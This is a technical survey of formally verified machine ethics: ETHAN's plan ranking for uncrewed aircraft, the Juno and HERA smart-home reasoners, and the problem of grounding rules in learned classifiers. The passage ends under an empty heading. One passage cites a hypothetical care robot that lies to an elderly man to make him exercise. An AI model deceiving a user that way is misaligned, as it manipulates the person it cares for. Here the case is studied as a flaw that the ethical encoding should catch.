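# Combining learned judgement of context with formally verified machine ethics: methods and open problems

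## Background: verified ethical agents and why they need learned context

Machine ethics is the study of how to build systems that take ethical considerations into account in their choices. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, describe its aim as making autonomous systems respect the ethical, legal and social norms of the places they work in. One strand of the field writes ethical rules in logic and proves mathematically that an agent follows them. Such a proof assumes that somebody has already settled which facts hold, which rules apply, and which rule takes priority in a conflict. A few engineers can settle most of this in advance for an aircraft on a runway, but they cannot do so completely for a family's house, so designers would like to use components trained on data to settle the rest.

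James Moor's 2009 paper *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sorts machines by the role ethics plays in them. An ethical impact agent merely has ethical consequences, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. Neither kind needs to reason about ethics itself. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, because that goal is ambitious enough to matter and does not require a machine to become a person.

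*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) illustrates the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents with a smart home whose software can switch on the lights and attempt to evacuate the residents. If the designer wires a smoke detector to a siren, the home is an implicit ethical agent. If the software represents the fire, the residents' safety and the cost of electricity, and compares its options in those terms, it is an explicit one. It then has an *ethical encoding*, meaning the explicit rules, utilities or priorities it uses to reason about what is permissible. Because such an agent cannot choose its own standards of right and wrong, Dennis and Fisher hold the developer or deployer responsible for making sure that its reasoning is sound, and they argue for verifying the reasoning on that basis.

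### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

An ethical encoding can be written by a designer or learned through training. Wallach, Allen and Smit called these the top-down and bottom-up approaches, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) adopts their division. In the top-down approach, the designer picks an ethical theory or a set of rules and builds a decision procedure around it. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns to tell right from wrong using labelled examples or trial and error. Delphi, a language model that predicts moral judgements, is a well-known bottom-up system. Its training drew on 1.7 million human annotations, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

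Explicit rules and learned systems have nearly opposite weaknesses. Explicit rules can be inspected and their properties proved, but Charisi and colleagues think they are best suited to limited domains where the designer can predict the context. Someone also has to turn continuous sensor readings into discrete propositions before any rule can apply. Learned systems cope better with situations that nobody listed, but they are hard to certify because it is unclear whether a solution that works most of the time will work in the next case. They also still depend on a choice of moral theory. If a system learns only from the consequences of actions, not their motives, whoever selected the data has chosen part of its theory.

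A hybrid design combines an explicit encoding with at least one *learned component*, a part whose behaviour is fitted to data. Charisi and colleagues knew of no implemented hybrid ethical reasoner in 2017, but they sketched three possible designs. In the first, a fixed policy governs decisions that might lead to a death, while the system learns its owner's preferences about autonomy. In the second, learned judgement is the default, with hand-written rules for certain contexts. In the third, the system learns to recognise the ethical implications of its actions, and a written theory handles the rest. By 2024 Dennis and Fisher were describing hybrids as an emerging field, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes one that combines explicit norms with an agent that learns by reward. Hybrids are appealing because the explicit encoding offers transparency and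 deduction, and the learned component offers adaptation. Whether a combined system keeps the deduction is less obvious, and depends on what a proof about an agent consists of.

### Formal verification, time and obligation

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a property stated in logic. For the smart home, the property φ might be that the home attempts an evacuation whenever there is a fire. A deductive proof derives φ from a logical description of the system, ψ, written ⊢ ψ ⇒ φ. *Model checking* instead explores every run of a model M and confirms that φ holds in all of them, written M ⊨ φ. If the model of the home contains two background facts (fire, daylight) and two actions (lights, evacuation), each either true or false, there are 16 combinations. A tester might try five of them, whereas a model checker goes through all 16 and every sequence of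 them that the model allows.

Properties of this kind need a vocabulary for time. Ethical ones often need a vocabulary for duty as well, which *deontic logic* supplies.

| Operator | Meaning | Example from the smart home |
|---|---|---|
| □ | always | □(fire → evacuation attempt): whenever there is a fire, the home attempts an evacuation |
| ◇ | eventually | □(fire → ◇ residents outside): after any fire starts, the residents are outside at some later point |
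| O | obligation | fire → O(evacuation attempt): if there is a fire, the home ought to attempt an evacuation |
| F | prohibition | (fire ∧ dark) → F(lights off): in a fire at night, the home must not switch the lights off |
| P | permission | dark → P(lights on): after dark, the home may switch the lights on |

The temporal operators describe what happens in a run, while the deontic ones describe what ought to happen, so an obligation can remain in force while the agent violates it. For example, a home whose siren fails still ought to have evacuated its residents. Verifying conduct requires connecting the two kinds of operator. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, review work by Ghosh and Smith, who do this by classing the actions in a model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then model-checking temporal properties of an uncrewed aircraft.

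The properties a model checker can prove depend heavily on the model. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a robot that should stop people from walking into a hole. Earlier experiments had used small physical robots, but exhaustive checking requires a finite number of states, so they rebuilt the scene on a five-by-five grid with two simulated humans. They proved that the robot always reached its own target. They could not prove that no human ever fell in, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and the person. They did prove a narrower property for each human: if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the person had fallen. This is a *conditional guarantee*, a proved property that holds only if stated assumptions are true. Most proofs in machine ethics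 are of this type, so it is important to identify their assumptions.

### ETHAN: choosing the least unethical plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built their approach to verified ethical agents for uncrewed aircraft, and *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) gives the standard account of it. A belief-desire-intention agent makes the decisions. This is a program with explicit beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for reaching them. ETHAN, a language for programming ethical agents, is a small-scale example of the whole method. It treats ordinary operation as ethical by default, assuming that engineers have already checked the standard plans against the Rules of the Air. Ethical reasoning begins when no standard plan applies or the current one is not working.

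At that point the agent sends a separate planner its goal and the ethical principles relevant to the situation. The planner returns candidate plans, each annotated with the principles it risks violating. The agent then compares the plans using an *ethical policy*, which ranks the principles from least to most serious. The planner does not have access to this ranking.

The order depends on context. "Do not harm people" is abstract, and moving ten metres to the left may endanger somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but nobody when it is in the air. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper on the prototype by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, therefore treats each flight phase (taxiing, take-off, landing) as one *context*, a set of situations in which the same ethical encoding applies. The policy entry E(c, φ, i) means that violating φ in context c has rank i, where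 a higher number is graver. One plan is more ethical than another if its gravest violation has a lower rank. If those ranks are equal, the plan with fewer violations at the highest rank where their counts differ is more ethical.

In one of their cases, an uncrewed aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner returns three routes.

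| Plan | Principles at risk, with rank | Gravest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | collision with a crewed aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. Going straight on would violate only one principle and either turn would violate two, but the agent compares the severity of violations before their number. The number decides another case, in which an aircraft short of fuel must land either in a field with power lines or on an empty public road. Both options risk damage to critical infrastructure (rank 4), but the field also risks a collision with objects on the ground (rank 3), so the agent lands on the road.

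For the proof, the team used a third scenario, in which an intruding aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or vanish at any moment. The model checker explored every order in which the available plans could succeed or fail. One of the properties it confirmed was

□( B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄) ),

where B means "the agent believes". In words: whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan violates principle φ₃, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried violates φ₃ or the graver φ₄. Corresponding formulas covered the other principles. Each check took between 21 and 25 seconds and explored 54 states, which is tiny, and the team left open how the method scales. Together the formulas establish that the agent violates a principle only when its remaining options are at least as bad. The B in them matters, and the 2016 abstract states the limit openly: the agent picks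 the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

### Where learning could enter

The proof does not address whether the agent's beliefs are correct. The prototype had no general planner that could make mistakes; the team wrote a stand-in for each scenario, with the annotations already in place. The agent was also given its principles and their order.

An error in any of these inputs can make the agent act unethically even though the proof still holds. If the planner overlooks the staff member, the right turn carries only the rank 1 annotation, and the agent steers towards a person. It does the same with complete annotations if nobody put "do not collide with people" on the list, or if the policy ranks people at 2 and airport hardware at 3. In all three cases the agent still picks the least unethical plan according to the inputs it was given. The published code listing for the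 brake failure gives the ranks in reverse, with damage to the agent's own aircraft at 4 and a collision with a crewed one at 1. This is presumably a slip, but an agent using those ranks would steer the aircraft straight on.

Drechsler and Plump make the same point about persuasion, with a reasoner that compares actions by ranked properties in much the same way. Their program ranks an honest recommendation above one that relies on misleading emotional pressure, provided that the second has been marked as manipulation. If the world model misclassifies it, a formally correct decision can still be a bad one. They conclude that any such proof is relative to the chosen specification and world model.

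Designers who want data to do some of this work therefore have three inputs to consider, along with two later steps that a learned component could take over:

1. The facts. Rules mention *morally relevant facts* such as "there is a fire" or "this person is being manipulated", and ETHAN's annotations are facts of this sort about plans. *Grounding* is the task of deciding from sensor data or text which of them are true. In the smart home, a classifier might do it from smoke readings and camera images.
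2. The rules. Instead of writing the list of principles, a designer could derive it from cases that people have already judged.
3. The priorities. A home might learn from its residents how much weight privacy has against safety, and whether the answer changes when a guest is staying.
4. The verdict. A model such as Delphi can take a description of a situation and return a moral judgement directly, with no list of principles in between. Some philosophers doubt that morality can be written down as rules at all, and for them this may be the natural place for learning.
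5. The choice of action. In reinforcement learning, an agent acquires a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, by trial and error under a reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds a reasoning unit to such an agent. The unit derives obligations from morally relevant facts by means of *default rules*, which treat a fact as a reason for an action unless a stronger reason overrides it.

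The motive in every case is that situations are too varied to list. ETHAN could use a list because its makers assumed that they knew all the contexts and that the aircraft was in only one at a time. Dennis and colleagues saw that without the second assumption, if one context ranks φ₁ against φ₂ and an overlapping one ranks φ₁ against φ₃, the agent has no basis for comparing φ₂ with φ₃. Contexts overlap daily in a house, where it may be night, with a child asleep, a carer visiting, and smoke in the kitchen, probably from burnt toast. Moor regarded the lack of common-sense knowledge as probably the most serious objection to ethical machines, because computers do best in well-defined domains and ethics depends on knowing how the world ordinarily works. Models trained on large amounts of human text and behaviour are the obvious candidates to supply some of that knowledge.

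The proof needs a different kind of guarantee from the one learned components supply. Drechsler and Plump point out that training can make a bad outcome very unlikely but still leave some probability of it. A verified invariant excludes the outcome within the modelled system. Learning may weaken the guarantee more at some of the five places than at others. Dennis and Fisher note that if a system learns an explicit set of rules, existing verification techniques still apply to the result, whereas purely bottom-up systems allow at most probabilistic conclusions under strong assumptions. Verification can thus establish more about a smart home with a learned fire detector and hand-written rules than about one whose evacuation decision comes directly from a neural network. For any such design, the question is which guarantees still hold when one of these inputs is learned, and under what conditions.

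## Writing contexts by hand and proving properties of them

A system with no learned component provides a baseline for measuring what is lost when learning is added. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built one called Juno, described in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). Its designers write every context by hand, and a model checker can then check every combination of contexts the agent might meet. Unlike ETHAN, which was given its ranking of principles, Juno has an explicit way to detect a context and adjust the ethical encoding, and it allows several contexts to hold at once.

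### Guards and updates

Juno describes a context with a *context specification*, a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The *guard formula* φ is a logical formula that is true in exactly the situations belonging to the context. The update function f takes an ethical encoding and returns a variant suited to those situations. The encoding can consist of utilities, obligations or something else, so context specifications can be used with many kinds of ethical reasoner.

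The simplest example is a smart home that saves energy. Every ten minutes it checks whether a light is on. If so, it calculates the utility of having the light off, and switches it off if the utility is greater than zero. Having the lights off always adds 1 to the utility, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility subtracts 10 during the day and evening but nothing at night, when people do not need to see.

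| Context | Value of lights off | Value of poor visibility | Does switching off cause poor visibility? | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | −10 | No | 1 | Switch off |
| Evening | 1 | −10 | Yes | 1 − 10 = −9 | Leave on |
| Night | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 + 0 = 1 | Switch off |

The home uses the same encoding for day and evening, and its behaviour differs only because a lamp doesn't affect visibility in daylight. Actions have the same physical consequences in the evening and at night, so only the change of encoding makes the home act differently. If the home misclassified evening as night, it would therefore switch the lights off even though it correctly predicted the darkness.

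### The reasoner inside Juno

Juno relies on HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) for its moral judgements. HERA is a software library that can assess one situation under several moral theories. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) gives two practical reasons for including more than one theory. An action that is acceptable under several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people, and a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its principles conflict.

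A HERA model lists the available actions, the background facts and the possible consequences. *Mechanisms* specify when each consequence occurs. For example, people can see if it is day or the lights are on. Utilities give the value of each item. HERA defines cause using the but-for test, under which x causes y if both are true and y would have been false had x been false.

The utilitarian reasoner adds up the utilities for each option and permits only the options with the highest total. The Kantian reasoner forbids using anyone merely as a means. If an action affects a person on the way to its goal, the goal must also affect that person positively. In symbols, the condition is means(p) → end(p) for every person p.

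The theories can conflict even on ordinary decisions. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a mother who has not yet wrapped her Christmas presents. The home could turn on a video game, which would keep her child quiet but is bad for the child. The utilitarian choice is to turn the game on and say nothing, because the mother will then watch her favourite television show, which has a higher utility than wrapping. The Kantian choice is to turn the game on and remind her about the presents, so that the child benefits from the goal. Under a third theory, the principle of double effect, the home must do neither, because both options use something bad to obtain something good.

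### The reasoning cycle

Juno repeats the same steps for as long as it runs:

1. Perceive. It imports the current percepts (facts reported by its surroundings) as beliefs, and removes earlier perceptual beliefs that it no longer observes.
2. Infer. Hand-written rules add further beliefs, such as an obligation that will fall due later.
3. Update. It discards its current ethical model, returns to a default model, and applies the update function of every context whose guard is true.
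4. Judge. HERA works out which actions are permissible and Juno selects one. If there are none, Juno selects a default action called "do nothing".
5. Act. It executes the selected action, and clean-up rules then remove beliefs that the action has made obsolete.

Every cycle starts from the default model, so settings from an old context can't carry over, and each update function only needs to list what it changes. In one published default model, safety has a utility of 50, being able to see has a utility of 10, and consuming electricity has a utility of −1. The night update leaves safety at 50, lowers the utility of seeing to 0, gives being awake a utility of −1, and marks being awake as bad for the residents.

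Dennis and colleagues derive directly from this cycle that whenever Juno executes an action other than "do nothing", HERA has judged that action permissible. The exception is a weakness because Juno falls back on inaction without assessing it, and in a burning house inaction may be the worst choice.

### When contexts overlap

Several guards can be true together, and Juno then applies the corresponding updates one after another. If two of them gave different values to the same consequence, the result would depend on which came last. Juno therefore requires its context specifications to be *consistent*. For utilities, the requirement is

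if φ ∧ φ′ ≠ ⊥, then u(c) = u′(c) for every consequence c that both updates change.

Here ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so the condition applies to pairs of guards that can both be true. A matching clause covers statements about whether something is good or bad for a person.

Suppose a designer adds a fire context that restores the value of seeing to 10, since people need to find the door. The night context sets the same value to 0, and fires can happen at night, so the two contexts are inconsistent. The designer could fix this by narrowing the night guard to "night and no fire". The consistency requirement exposes the conflict, but a person still has to decide which context should take precedence.

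Applying the condition also takes knowledge of the world. In propositional logic, "day" and "night" are unrelated symbols, so both can be true at once. The lights example, where poor visibility has the value −10 by day and 0 by night, would therefore fail the condition as written. Someone has to add that day excludes night, which is trivial here but less so for pairs like "guest staying" and "house empty".

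The method takes little computation at run time. Juno looks up each guard in its belief base, in time proportional to the length of the formula, and checks each context once per cycle. It treats anything missing from the belief base as false, including a fire that no sensor has reported.

### Proving that the home evacuates

The full case study is a home that can turn on the lights, turn on a games console, or evacuate the house. Its contexts include daytime, being awake at night, fire, noisy children, and a parent watching television or wrapping presents. Leaving the house normally carries a small penalty, which the fire context sets to zero.

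The utilitarian agent does nothing on a normal day, turns on the lights in the evening, and evacuates in a fire. It turns on the console when the children are noisy and the parent wants to wrap presents or watch television. The Kantian agent turns it on only when the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent watching television.

Dennis and colleagues then proved, automatically and for both agents, the property

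□( B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate) ).

The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. The new operator, D, means that the agent has attempted an action.

The Kantian principle only vetoes actions and cannot rank the rest. On an evening with quiet children, an agent using it alone would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. The team therefore let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions it allowed, at least in their tests. The proof for the Kantian agent presumably depends on this second step too, since a veto alone gives no reason to prefer evacuation to any other permitted action.

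The proof covers every combination of true and false guards, and every possible sequence of those combinations. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) explains how to set up such a search in the toolkit that contains Juno. The engineer lists every percept that can influence the agent, then builds an artificial environment that supplies a random subset of them, by default a new one after each action. The model checker follows every possible subset, including ones no real house would produce.

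As with ETHAN, the proof covers only the agent's choices given its beliefs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) sets out the approach and explains that it leaves out the physical world because that world is continuous and unpredictable, so nobody can prove that a given action will achieve its purpose.

As a result, actions in the artificial environment have no effect on later percepts. Dennis illustrates this in the manual with a car that accelerates towards the speed limit. The property "if the car accelerates, it eventually reaches the limit" is false in this environment, since the engine or the speed sensor might be broken. An engineer can instead prove that if accelerating always leads the car to eventually believe it is at the limit, then the car eventually finishes its task.

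The same holds for the smart home, where an engineer could not prove □(fire → ◇ residents outside) in this way without assuming that evacuation attempts succeed. The operator ◇ also sets no deadline, so an agent that waited an hour before evacuating would satisfy the formula. In practice the search probably rules out most delays, because it includes runs where the fire percept disappears after one cycle and never returns. In those runs, an agent that waited would no longer have a reason to evacuate.

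### Two classes of property

Evacuating in a fire is an easy property to choose because nobody disputes it. Many ethical questions have no agreed answer, so there is no correct output to compare the system's output with. Dennis and Fisher propose two classes of property that engineers can still check. The first is whether the program correctly implements its ethical theory, whatever the theory's merits. The second is whether the designers chose the right rules, which they test on scenarios where the right action is clear. These correspond roughly to verification (building the system correctly) and validation (building the correct system) in engineering.

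Dennis and Fisher illustrate correct implementation with Asimov's three science-fiction laws of robotics. A robot must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself, with earlier laws taking priority. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the laws have obvious shortcomings as ethics, but they work well as a test case. In the example, a robot works near a human who may walk towards a dangerous object. A planner suggests places where the robot could intercept the human, and a component called the governor ranks these suggestions by the laws.

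For the proof, the researchers kept only the governor and gave it all possible annotations on two or three candidate tasks. For the First Law, each pair of tasks has three possibilities: task 1 keeps the human further from danger, task 2 does, or they are equal. If all three laws vary in this way, two tasks give 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, so they give 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations if every comparison varies independently. The model checker confirmed, for example, that if the governor selected a task violating the Third Law, every other available task violated the First or the Second.

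Dennis and colleagues had earlier proved a similar property of the robot that tries to keep two people out of a hole. It selected an action that would let a human fall only when all its other options would too. Someone could still fall in when no available action would keep both people out.

A different test checks whether the designers chose the right rules. For the aircraft short of fuel, the researchers added a field with people in it and an empty field to the existing options of the power-line field and the public road. The model checker tried every combination of available options and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft landed on the road only when no empty field was available. The consequences of each option stayed fixed, and only the options' availability varied. If the designers had ranked damage to infrastructure as harmless, this check would have failed even with a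 flawless implementation.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023), a set of lecture slides, adds a group of "sanity checks" for overriding safety concerns and legal constraints. The evacuation property belongs in this group. It tests the rules over all contexts at once instead of in one detailed scenario.

### The home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher argue that such checks are needed even when the rules are explicit and the people affected can read them and sign them off. Some designers would call such a system correct by construction and skip the checks. Dennis and Fisher cite a failure from their own work on Juno, in which the home was using the principle of double effect. This principle comes from Catholic theology and governs actions with both good and bad consequences. Roughly, it allows bad consequences as unintended side effects but not as the means to a good end.

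In the example it is dark and there is a fire. The designers wanted the home to turn on the lights so that people could see, and to evacuate them. The published model has four mechanisms:

- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or there is daylight.
- People leave the house if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

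The lights being on has a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The intended consequence of an evacuation attempt is that people leave the house, and the intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on.

The printed model gives no other utilities, so the calculations below take the rest as 0. It also has no mechanism for danger, although Dennis's slides include one in which a fire puts the house in danger. The formal definition allows only one action per option, but the accompanying text lists "doing both" as an option. Without this combined option, nobody could escape in the dark.

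With those assumptions, turning on the lights and evacuating scores −1 + 10 = 9. Evacuating without lights scores 0, because nobody can find the way out, and turning on the lights alone scores −1. A utilitarian reasoner would therefore do both. The table applies the five conditions of the principle of double effect to that option and to an evacuation in daylight, when the lights are unnecessary.

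| Condition | Lights and evacuation, in the dark | Evacuation alone, in daylight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | Passes: both actions have utility 0 | Passes: utility 0 |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | **Fails:** "lights on" is intended and has utility −1 | Passes as worded: "people leave the house" has utility 0 |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | **Fails:** the intended consequences have utilities −1 and 0 | **Fails:** the only intended consequence has utility 0 |
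| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | **Fails:** "lights on" (−1) is a cause of "people are safe" (10) | Passes: nothing bad happens |
| 5. The total utility is positive | Passes: 9 | Passes: 10 |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to condition 4. If the lights had been off, people could not have seen, so they would not have left and would not have been safe. The lights are therefore a but-for cause of the rescue, and since they have a negative utility, the principle forbids using them. The size of the harm makes no difference, so one unit of electricity rules out a rescue worth ten and would also rule out one worth a million.

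Conditions 2 and 3 also fail, for unrelated reasons. Condition 2 fails because the model lists the lights being on as something the home intends. Elsewhere in the paper, the example of an intended consequence of turning on the lights is that people can see, which would have passed. Condition 3 fails because the only intended consequence listed for evacuation is that people leave the house, and leaving has no value of its own here. Because the model doesn't list people's safety as an intended consequence, the home as printed would not evacuate people even at noon.

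Two of the printed formulas differ from their descriptions. The formula for condition 2 requires every intended consequence to have a utility above zero, although the text allows zero. Lindner and colleagues and Bentzen and colleagues both allow zero in their formulas, so the stricter sign is probably a misprint. If it is not, the daylight evacuation fails condition 2 too. The new formula for condition 4 rules out a bad consequence causing either a good or a neutral one, whereas the original formula rules out only its causing a good one. The dark evacuation fails under either version.

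The other actions are also impermissible, because turning on the lights without evacuating fails conditions 2, 3 and 5, and evacuating in the dark fails conditions 3 and 5. Lindner and colleagues treat the principle as not applying to inaction. Juno's reasoning cycle has no permissible action to select, so it defaults to "do nothing" and leaves the residents in the fire.

### Repairing the model

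The Juno team could not agree on a satisfactory solution at the time. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would have a utility of 0 and the electricity use a utility of −1. Since the electricity bill does not help anyone escape, condition 4 is met, and so is condition 2 as worded. The default model in the 2021 paper already had a separate variable for electricity.

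Condition 3 still fails after this repair. The home evacuates only if the designer also adds people's safety to the intended consequences of an evacuation attempt. Together, the two changes satisfy all five conditions, provided condition 2 allows utilities of zero.

A fuller version of the model in Dennis's slides has a further problem because it assigns a utility of −1 to people leaving the house. Leaving is the means to their safety, so condition 4 would fail even in daylight, and moving the cost of electricity would not help. The 2021 case study avoids this because its fire context sets the utility of leaving to zero. A context update can therefore determine whether the principle permits an evacuation.

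It is also doubtful whether moving a harm downstream is a principled repair, because the designer only attaches the same −1 to a different variable and nothing about the house changes. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that lies to an elderly man, Mr Smith, telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. His false belief has a utility of −1, it motivates him to exercise, and his resulting health has a utility of 5. The principle forbids the lie because the false belief is a means to his health. If a designer moved the −1 from the false belief to a later loss of trust, the principle would permit the lie with a total utility of 4. The move that rescues the residents could thus excuse almost any deception. The formal conditions cannot distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to judge where the harm really lies.

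### Why sign-off is not enough

A resident who read the smart home's model would probably approve it, because each line is reasonable on its own. Electricity costs money, people need light to find the door, and safety matters more than a lamp. The failure appears only when the reasoner combines these lines. Even Dennis and Fisher, who know the formalism far better than a resident would, had not fully grasped the consequences of condition 4. Translating the mechanisms into plain English would make them easier to read, but it would not reveal what follows from them.

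Dennis and Fisher accept that questioning stakeholders more carefully about what they want might help, but note that this is not always possible, for instance when a system adapts to its users' values over time. Better questioning would also leave much of the problem in this case unsolved. The residents' values were clear, since everybody wanted the home evacuated, but those values were translated wrongly into intentions, utilities and causes.

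A model checker can find this failure if somebody uses it to check the evacuation property. It then returns a *counterexample*, a specific run in which the agent believes there is a fire and never attempts to evacuate. This is much more useful than a bare "no", but it does not list every cause of the failure. A designer who blamed condition 4 and moved the electricity cost would have to run the check again to discover that condition 3 also fails. Users who edit their encodings later would also have to rerun the check.

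Verification is also limited to the properties that somebody thought to write down. Evacuation is an obvious one, but a rule that disadvantages a lodger or a visiting carer may go undetected if nobody consults them. Dennis and colleagues raise this problem in their ethics statement, asking who counts as a stakeholder and who is excluded from consultation. They also warn against treating the method as a complete solution.

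### What limits the hand-written approach

The most immediate limit is the number of combinations of contexts to check, which is 2ⁿ for n independent yes-or-no guards. Ten guards give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give about a billion. Because any combination may follow any other, the number of possible transitions grows even faster, reaching about a million with ten guards. Even for a small exercise in Dennis's manual, with a rescue robot on a two-by-three grid, the tool takes several minutes to build the model of 3,546 states.

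Engineers can shrink the search by telling the model checker that some combinations of conditions never occur. It is safe enough to assume that day and night never coincide. Assuming that the smoke alarm sounds only when there is a fire would also halve part of the search, but the proof would then not cover false alarms, such as those caused by burnt toast. The manual warns that assumptions of this kind may exclude behaviour that occurs in the real environment.

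Contexts can also conflict with one another. The general definition of a context-sensitive reasoner requires "some conflict resolution strategy" to merge the encodings, but does not provide one. Juno accepts only consistent specifications, so it does not need one, and Dennis and colleagues leave conflicting contexts to future work. A designer therefore has to find and settle every conflict in advance. With twenty contexts, there are 190 pairs to check. Narrowing one guard to settle a conflict may also leave a situation that no context covers, and the default values then apply even if they do not suit it.

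The largest gap is grounding. Juno relies on its environment to assemble the relevant facts beforehand, so it receives "fire", "night" and "the children are noisy" as symbols that are either true or false. Dennis lists how to obtain this information among the open questions in her slides.

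## Learning to recognise the facts that the rules mention

Suppose that a trained classifier supplies the belief that there is a fire, Juno's verified reasoner decides what to do, and the classifier misses, say, 2% of fires. During those fires the home never believes that anything is burning, so the property □( B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate) ) holds even though the residents are still in the house. The proof is still valid, and would be even if the classifier never reported a fire.

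The residents want the same property without the B:

□( fire ⇒ ◇D(evacuate) ).

This follows from the proved property together with □( fire ⇒ ◇B(fire) ), which means that whenever there is a fire, the home eventually believes that there is one. Nobody can guarantee this second property for a classifier fitted to data. Engineers therefore need a weaker statement about the classifier, and a way to work out what it implies about the home's behaviour.

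Many morally relevant facts are harder to recognise than a fire, because no sensor registers them directly. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who sees a ball roll into the street and infers that a child may follow. It lists grounding among the problems that earlier combinations of neural networks and logic still faced, and leaves the "symbolic-to-physical gap" to future work. Manipulation is even harder to recognise, since people who have heard a whole conversation may disagree about whether anyone was manipulated.

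There are four broad ways to handle the classifier's errors, and they rest on different assumptions.

| Approach | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Check every combination of facts | The reasoner follows its rules whatever it believes | Nothing about the classifier, so it establishes nothing about the classifier either |
| Put measured error rates into a probabilistic model | The probability that the whole system reaches a bad outcome | The test data represent the conditions of use |
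| Predict a set of contexts by conformal prediction | The set contains the true context with a chosen probability | New situations are exchangeable with the calibration examples |
| Verify the network itself | A stated relation between inputs and outputs holds throughout a region | Somebody can define the fact in terms of inputs |

### Checking every combination of facts

The proof about Juno is of this type. Because the search included every mistaken set of percepts, a classifier's error can make the agent apply the wrong rule but can't make it reason badly from the percepts it receives. However, the search treats a mistake that happens once in a million evenings the same as one that happens every evening.

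Allowing facts to be partly true does not change this. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) describes a fuzzy-logic reasoner for medical and similar settings. In fuzzy logic, a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and a *membership function* converts each raw reading into such a degree. One set of rules turns the degrees into a level of ethical risk, and another turns the risk into a decision. To verify the rules, Dyoub and Lisi translate them into a graph and search it for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. For instance, a rule can never fire if it depends on a proposition that nothing else supplies. These checks cover only the rules, so a rule base could pass all of them even if its membership function classed thick smoke as "low".

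### Turning a probability into a belief

A classifier usually outputs a probability, while Juno's guards need a plain true or false, so somebody has to choose a threshold. The lights example shows what the choice depends on. Switching the lights off saves electricity (+1), and the resulting darkness costs 10 in the evening and nothing at night. If the home gives probability p to night and 1 − p to evening, the expected utility of switching off is

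1 − 10(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only if p > 0.9. At p = 0.8, night is four times as likely as evening, but switching off has an expected utility of −1. A home that simply adopted the likeliest label would believe "night" and leave its residents in the dark.

The right threshold for fire is very different. In the default model quoted earlier, safety has a utility of 50. If an unnecessary evacuation carries a penalty of 1, evacuating is better when 50q > 1 − q, where q is the probability of fire. This means evacuating whenever q is above 1/51, or about 2%. A home with that threshold would often evacuate its residents for false alarms such as burnt toast. Residents who objected would in effect be saying that the penalty should be larger. When the facts were certain, the exact penalty didn't matter, because any small penalty led to the same choice. Utilities written for a reasoner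 that is sure of its facts may therefore need revising before anyone multiplies them by probabilities.

Rankings are harder to combine with probabilities. Drechsler and Plump note that their priorities give only an order, so a priority of 100 is not twice as valuable as one of 50. Calculating an expected value requires knowing how much more one priority matters than another. If an agent compares plans strictly by rank and counts every possible violation, it will accept a certain but less serious violation to avoid even a tiny chance of a grave one. If it ignores improbable violations, someone has to decide how improbable they must be, because the ranking does not provide a cut-off.

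The calculation also requires that when a neural network gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the answer is correct about 90% of the time. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the probabilities neural networks attach to their answers are typically poor estimates of the true ones. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, rescales them.

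### Putting measured errors into the model

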